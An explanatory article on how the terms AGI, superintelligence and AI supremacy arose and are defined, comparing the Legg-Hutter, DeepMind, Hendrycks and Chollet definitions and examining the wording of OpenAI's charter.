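# AGI, Superintelligence and "AI Supremacy": What the Terms Mean and How They Are Used in Geopolitical Debate

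## Background: the three terms and how they came to be linked

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence, sometimes abbreviated ASI, is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. Both terms began among researchers, who still disagree on how wide the range must be and how close the match. AI supremacy is a political term for a lead in AI large enough to let one country set conditions for others, whether militarily, economically or through control of technology. By 2026, the three terms were appearing together in company announcements, pitches to investors and arguments about China, usually on the assumption that one leads to the next.

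### Narrow and general AI

For much of its history, AI meant machines that did one kind of job. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. Researchers call such systems narrow. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including some that its makers did not anticipate.

Generality (how many tasks a system can handle) and level (how well it handles them) are separate dimensions. Musser (2026) illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, while the first large language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything.

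Google DeepMind researchers built a grading scheme on this distinction in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) quotes its definitions. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", and generality is their breadth, or the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. According to the summary of the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, ranks one step below the top for performance but is still narrow. The AI systems of 2024 could do far more tasks but reached only "Emerging", the lowest grade for anything that counts as AI.

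A stronger Go program therefore does not by itself bring anyone closer to AGI. AGI and superintelligence both require breadth, but superintelligence requires a higher level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, rules out AlphaGo as a superintelligence because it lacks this breadth.

Language models changed this. They are programs that learn from an enormous quantity of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Although that task is narrow, doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the finished model can translate or write code without separate training for each. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the range of things people can ask of such a model "becomes open-ended".

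Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They train and run those models using compute, or computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth in "effective compute" into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They warn that all three factors are uncertain.

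### A name from the margins

AI research began with the goal of building thinking machines. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which he still updates, describes how mainstream researchers turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so hard.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland that warned of an arms race. Most of the paper concerns nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could assemble almost any product, including copies of themselves. It also discusses AI from the abstract onwards, and in a section near the end Gubrud argues that AI could create much the same dangers on its own. He defined artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain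 in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military".

Gubrud's text, the first to use the word AGI, already contains most of today's argument about supremacy. Gubrud reasoned that people limit the pace of arms production and war because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist. Machines able to replace the human brain would remove that limit, and a government could copy them without spending twenty years educating each one. At human level, they might also help design their own successors and set off "an explosion of intelligence".

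Its conclusion is different, though. Writing about nanotechnology, Gubrud thought it "unlikely that any nation will ever gain such a decisive lead", because rivals would hurry to catch up and nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack for a long time. He still expected a race, driven by each country's fear that another might pull ahead, and wanted arms control and a shared international security system to prevent it.

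Shane Legg, an AI researcher, coined the term again a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI" and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

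The term AGI had two rather different definitions before many people used it. Gubrud had measured AGI against the human brain and against the jobs it could take over. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, describes a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. This definition makes neither of Gubrud's comparisons and puts much more emphasis on learning.

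The term "AGI" remained little used for years. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked of building real thinking machines "a nutcase". By Wang's count, about 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel said the workshop made him realise how many AI researchers hoped to build such machines but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations. Yearly conferences followed from 2008. As late as August 2010, Demis Hassabis, who now heads Google DeepMind, hesitated on stage in San Francisco before saying "AGI", according to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

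Some colleagues resented the new label. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the time, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In her view it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their effort on limited aims, although some of those aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped AI as a whole.

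### From research banner to company goal

Companies took up the term in the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, wrote AGI into its charter. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and efficient models drew wide attention in January 2025, has the same aim, Science News reported in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says firms first used the term as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass humans, and later made it a centrepiece of their marketing. Genewein and colleagues, who work for one such firm, describe the past decade more favourably, as a period in which human-level AI moved from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

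In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Within days, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test.

As the term AGI spread, people also began using it for more capable systems. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) discusses the journalist's book *The AGI Chronicles*, whose subtitle refers to a race to superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, gives a single definition for both terms. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence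 in 2024, and a writer quoted in Mind Matters calls superintelligence "the hot new flavor", introduced once talk of AGI had become commonplace. Goertzel's circle had kept the two terms distinct. They fully expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", but did not include that forecast in their definition of AGI. Treating the terms as synonyms skips the question of whether, and how fast, AGI would become superintelligence.

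### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI systems now produce research results and finish large engineering jobs. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), and have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the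 goal without instructions. The most striking results still take a great deal of money and compute, and the systems' abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI, and Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster.

### The chain of claims

In public debate, people link the three terms by arguing that AGI will come soon, that superintelligence will follow, and that whoever has superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. In this argument, a lead in AI becomes supremacy.

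The expectation that AGI is near is based largely on trends such as the growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would reach about a thousand times its present level by the end of the decade. They find that path credible but also think current methods may reach their limits by then.

The classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1964 text jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Genewein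 and colleagues treat it as one of four routes to superintelligence that may run in parallel. The other three are more compute for the same kind of system, new kinds of system, and very large groups of AI systems working together. They also note that engineers can copy a digital system with everything it has learned, and speed it up with better hardware. They leave open how much bottlenecks would slow all this down.

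The claim about dominance depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. If each advance speeds up the next, a lead of a few months might widen until nobody could close it. Gubrud made a similar calculation for self-copying factories, in which a country that began one round of copying late would face a rival with about twice its forces. If progress is slower or rivals imitate quickly, the same head start matters much less. Each claim in the chain needs its own support. Gubrud took machine self-improvement seriously but still doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate, and one can expect AI to make a country rich without expecting superintelligence.

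Different groups emphasise different parts of the chain linking the three terms. Frontier labs say they are building AGI and superintelligence, and the AI Now Institute argues that this promise is central to their pitch for investment. Investors have responded with large sums. R&D World reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close.

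Security officials and analysts care most about who reaches AGI first. The language of a race entered American politics around 2017, and according to the AI Now Institute, both the Biden and Trump administrations used public investment and executive authority to support American firms. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines that race. The Marine Corps University Press article describes a hypothetical war between two AGI systems that wrecks nearly all advanced technology within hours and leaves neither side sure who won.

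Safety campaigners often accept that AGI is near and that superintelligence will follow, but they expect this to end in catastrophe rather than in victory for one side. The blogger jefftk, writing the day after attending a protest, cites the AI Futures Project's forecast of an intelligence explosion starting in 2027. He calls the labs' course "completely irresponsible" and far too likely to kill everyone.

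Critics of this language ask whose interests it serves. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that the available definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other concern, including the harm data centers do to the climate. It partly blames safety campaigners, arguing that their picture of all-powerful machines strengthens the belief that the United States must keep such machines out of China's hands.

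## AGI defined by comparison with human abilities

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman did not give a definition of AGI when they said it had arrived, but researchers have written several that are precise enough to apply. A usable definition must specify which tasks count, how well a machine must do them and, if it compares the machine with people, which people. Four well-known definitions, the oldest of which uses no human standard, differ on all of these points, and the same system can pass one and fail another.

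### Universal intelligence

After suggesting the name AGI, Shane Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute score for the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They rejected IQ as a model because an IQ score only places someone within a group. A relative scale like that would suit machines poorly, since some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and every advance in technology would shift the scale.

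In their framework an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a guessing game. Two coins fall, the player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern, and the agent's overall score combines its results in all of them:

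Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. Σ (sigma) means the sum over all of E. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

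The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.1. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the more complex one and nothing in the simpler one scores about 0.03. Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because chess is one environment among infinitely many and carries little weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only remembers which actions led to reward would outrank Deep Blue because it would pick up simple patterns in almost every environment.

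They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity, because nothing guarantees that the problems people care about are the ones with short descriptions.

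Nobody can compute the score, mainly because nobody can compute K(μ). To know that a program is the shortest one with a given output, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were writing a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence exactly even though no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. A practical version would test the agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with a measure that also counts how long a program runs. Legg and Veness took up that task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and called it "not straightforward".

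The definition is less neutral than it looks, because the score also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a constant to any complexity, and that the constant is small for reasonable machines. But a constant of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

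Legg and Hutter's formula also falls short as a definition of AGI because it sets no human level. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on their scale. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the brain is so specialised for human senses. The formula can rank machines in principle, but it cannot show when one has reached human level. It is still used to define "more intelligent". In 2026, for example, Genewein and colleagues described progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

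### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years after *Universal Intelligence*, Legg was one of the Google DeepMind researchers who brought comparison with humans back into the definition. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other has six levels of performance. They placed the example systems on the grid themselves and call the placements approximate.

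| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
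| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name.

To grade a system, an evaluator compares it on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so the models were Level 1 overall. The researchers consider Competent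 AGI the closest match to most older ideas of AGI.

Competent AGI, the lowest level that matches the traditional idea of AGI, is a more demanding standard than it first appears. The comparison group changes with the task, so a system has to match the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation, and so on across most fields, which no single person can do.

The grid's generality scale is much less developed than its performance scale. Morris and colleagues list no tasks and propose no benchmark. They write that a system passing the majority of a future benchmark would have the corresponding generality for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be "a very high percentage". A system that reaches the median on 60% of tasks would be Competent AGI under a simple majority rule but fall well short under a 90% rule. It is easier to show that a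 system falls short, since an evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

Other researchers have tried to refine the grid's treatment of generality or have rejected it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, has several grades, including one for agents that can work across the majority of human cognitive domains. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls the DeepMind definition "Not Feasible", arguing that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything and that the list of benchmarks would never end. That overstates the definition, since Morris and colleagues require only most tasks, but they do expect their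 benchmark to keep growing.

In a March 2026 follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They propose testing a system on private tasks it cannot have seen before, giving people the same tasks under the same conditions, and plotting where the system ranks among those people on each faculty.

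The new framework also changes which people AI systems are compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, whether or not they have the skill being tested. A system that is mediocre compared with professional programmers could look excellent compared with this group, because most of its members cannot program. "The 50th percentile" therefore means something different in each framework, although both come from the same company. Nobody can yet apply the new framework in full. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

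### A well-educated adult in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. It gives the result of this comparison as a numerical score. The paper's more than thirty authors include AI enthusiasts as well as sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

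Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each one 10% of the total score. Under their definition, a system that scores 100% is an AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

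| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
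| Long-term memory storage | keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, with the biggest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of "amnesia". A typical task in that domain is to recall the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't cover the systems of December 2026.

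The percentages look exact, but they depend on human judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give sample questions and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions, which a company could train its model to answer. With manual grading, however, two people may give the same system different totals.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" implies. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, full marks represent someone who has mastered every tested dimension. Many graduates could not solve the calculus problems or judge the musical ones. But the framework does not require the pooled expertise of many professions, so it is narrower than Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid.

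Legg and Hutter criticised this approach in 2007. Human intelligence tests assume that the person taking them is not just a collection of specialised tricks for answering test questions. A machine could be exactly that, and earn a respectable IQ score while being "next to useless" outside the test. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, add that a machine's score depends on both its capacity and its exposure to the tested material. A high or low score may only reflect whether that material was in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword questions and try similar new ones. This exposes crude memorisation, but it cannot fully separate capacity from exposure when the training data are secret.

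Some psychologists doubt that even people have a general intelligence to measure. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. For example, what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor at long-term planning. Her objection is stronger against a single total score than against a list of ten separate scores.

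### What an average hides

A system with full marks in eight of the ten domains and zero in the other two would average 80%. It would qualify as AGI if the pass mark were an average of 80%, but not if AGI required an adequate score in every domain.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They count only a score of 100% as AGI, so a system must meet the standard in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition this way and concludes that the models tested in 2025 do not pass. Scores below 100% can still mislead, because people may read 80% as "four-fifths of the way to AGI".

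*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes changing how the domain scores are combined into a total. It argues that a severe deficit in one core ability usually impairs the whole person, so a machine's total should reflect its weakest domains. It recalculates the total with a range of averages, from the ordinary arithmetic mean to others that give more weight to low scores. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any domain makes the total zero.

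| Rule for combining ten domains | Eight at 100%, two at 0% | Eight at 100%, two at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80% | 82% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 63% |
| Lowest domain decides | 0% | 10% |

The choice of averaging rule can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. Raising the two weak domains from 0% to 10% barely changes the ordinary average, but it raises the geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

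Under the lowest-domain rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, which hides the large improvement between them. The rule would also exclude people who clearly have general intelligence, such as a deaf adult, who would score close to zero in auditory processing. Most humans would fail even the milder requirement of scoring above the median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, since half of them are below the median on any given faculty. An average is better for tracking progress, and a minimum in each domain is better for deciding whether a machine can stand in for a person who needs all of those abilities at once, but neither provides a natural threshold for AGI.

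### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that adding up skills measures the wrong thing, because developers can give a system almost any skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. A chess program may play superbly without being able to learn anything else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one person picks up a new card game after three rounds and another needs three hundred, they may end up playing equally well, but the first learned more efficiently.

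In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A system that needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined as another to reach the same skill on an equally hard task gets half the credit. The full formula takes an average, weighted by likelihood, over all courses of training that would lead to the required skill, and then averages over all tasks in a chosen range.

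Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test departs from the practice. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "anything above zero is true". That rule fails in the test, where −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores the practice points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. If the simplest rule from practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to the score.

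Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, the same quantity that makes Legg and Hutter's score impossible to compute, so his formula also has to be approximated. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* classes his definition as a descendant of theirs, while Chollet calls it "a very different perspective". The two definitions differ sharply on the role of people. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for all possible minds, whereas Chollet holds that intelligence only has meaning over a stated range of tasks, and that the range that interests us is the human one. Human minds are specialised too. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest, and they can hardly handle four-dimensional shapes at all.

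To turn the definition into a test, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, the first of the ARC-AGI series. Each task has a few example pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to build the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. The test-taker gets three attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

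The design is meant to hold the formula's denominator constant. The tasks use no words, no symbols with learned meanings and no pictures of real things. They rely only on basic ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes, which some developmental psychologists believe humans are born with. Every task is different, so practice on one should help little with the next. Of the 1,000 tasks, 400 are for training and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

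He listed ARC's weaknesses himself. Nobody had shown that success on it predicts success at anything else, and the test did not measure how difficult it was to generalise to each task. The evidence on human performance came from only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them had solved each task. He also feared that someone would find a shortcut. Subasioglu and Subasioglu report that systems that had saturated the first ARC scored only in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, a successor built to resist memorisation and search. These early results are evidence that success on the first test did not carry over even to a closely related one, whatever later models have scored.

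An ARC score is the share of tasks a system solves. It is not adjusted for what the system knew beforehand, although that adjustment is central to Chollet's definition. Chollet recommends against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet has far more. Its score can show that it solves unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples, which is useful to know, but not that it learned efficiently over its whole history.

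Chollet also proposed a better format, in which the test-taker could request new examples and get feedback. The score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which has environments to explore, is closer to that idea than the original grids.

Efficient learning may still be only part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. A system that could learn quickly but had learned nothing yet would rate highly on Chollet's measure, though it would be of little use to an employer or an army until someone trained it.

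### Bodies, tools and inner workings

None of the four definitions requires a robot. They differ more over whether it matters how a system gets its results.

| Definition | Human standard | Physical body | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | none | not required | rewards earned, by any method |
| Morris and colleagues | adults with the skill in question | optional, though it adds generality | performance, including at learning new tasks |
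| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | not required, but sight and hearing are | performance on tests meant to isolate each ability |
| Chollet | human-like learning from human-like innate knowledge | not required | efficiency of learning, not finished skill |

Earlier ideas of general AI included more physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers dropped physical tasks from their definitions once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects.

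Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities on principle, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. But the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory they draw on does not require this. One standard list in that tradition has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) finds that the ten machine domains leave out six physical or sensory abilities on it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives sensorimotor skill half of its generality score. A system with perfect mental abilities and no physical ones could therefore be a complete AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but score only 50% for generality on the other scheme. The first measure is more useful for office work, and the second is more useful for factories or battlefields, which Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition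 included.

The dispute over inner workings concerns the difference between human-level and human-like intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define the first as thinking as well as people do and the second as thinking in the way people do. A machine could have either without the other. They want to define AGI by its architecture, including a link between the senses and a single body of knowledge that the system can revise without retraining. They argue that a definition covering only performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. Morris and colleagues answer that capabilities are easier to measure and matter more for a system's effects on the world. Language models also succeed without learning as humans do, which suggests that copying the brain is unnecessary. Morris and colleagues have the stronger position for judging whether AGI exists, because a machine's effects on an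 economy or an army depend on what it can do, whatever its design. The case for examining inner workings is better when the question is whether good test results will hold up in new conditions.

A model that cannot form lasting memories can keep notes in a file or reread a very long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, since rereading takes a lot of computation and does not scale to weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. The choice between them also affects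 whether one takes GPT-6 Astra's real ARC-AGI-3 result to be its score with reasoning preserved between requests or its score without.

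## AGI defined by work done, money earned and contract terms

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system takes over or the money it earns, which would interest an employer more than its memory or reasoning. OpenAI's definition is the best known, and from 2019 to 2026 it also mattered in a contract with Microsoft.

### The wording of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company published no test or threshold with the charter, and almost every word of the definition is open to dispute.

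The word "work" in the charter's definition has no qualifier, so it literally includes nursing, plumbing and farming. Most people who use the definition now leave these out. Scientific American describes how the usual meaning of AGI narrowed to tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. That version excludes physical labour and requires AI only to match humans, while the charter requires it to outperform them.

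Whether a machine does "most" work depends on the unit. Suppose desk jobs make up 40% of the hours people work and 60% of the wages they earn. A machine that did every desk job would then do most work by pay but not by hours. It also matters whether one counts tasks or whole occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper attributes the 69-year gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology. However, Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both forecasts. The clearest difference was that one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations.

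How much "economically valuable" work a system does depends on the prices used to measure it. If software makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of what people pay for, and the jobs still left to humans become a larger share. A system could therefore take over one kind of work after another and never reach "most" at current prices, though it might have passed that threshold long before at 2018 prices. Unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children, presumably doesn't count.

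The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what cost. A system that writes better legal briefs than a lawyer outperforms the lawyer on quality, but few clients would use it at a hundred times the fee. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman argued that customers should look at "the price per task" rather than the price per unit of text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, the company put Astra's cost per completed software task at about 57% below its predecessor's. Applying the charter's definition would require a comparison with human programmers, not with an earlier model.

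Supervision is part of that cost. If each attempt by an AI system costs $5, checking it takes $20 of an expert's time, and one attempt in four is good enough, each usable result costs $100. If nine in ten are good enough, the cost falls to about $28, although each attempt and each check still costs the same. "Highly autonomous" implies little supervision but sets no limit on it. *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 blog post by Brockman and Sutskever, uses the weaker phrase "automated systems".

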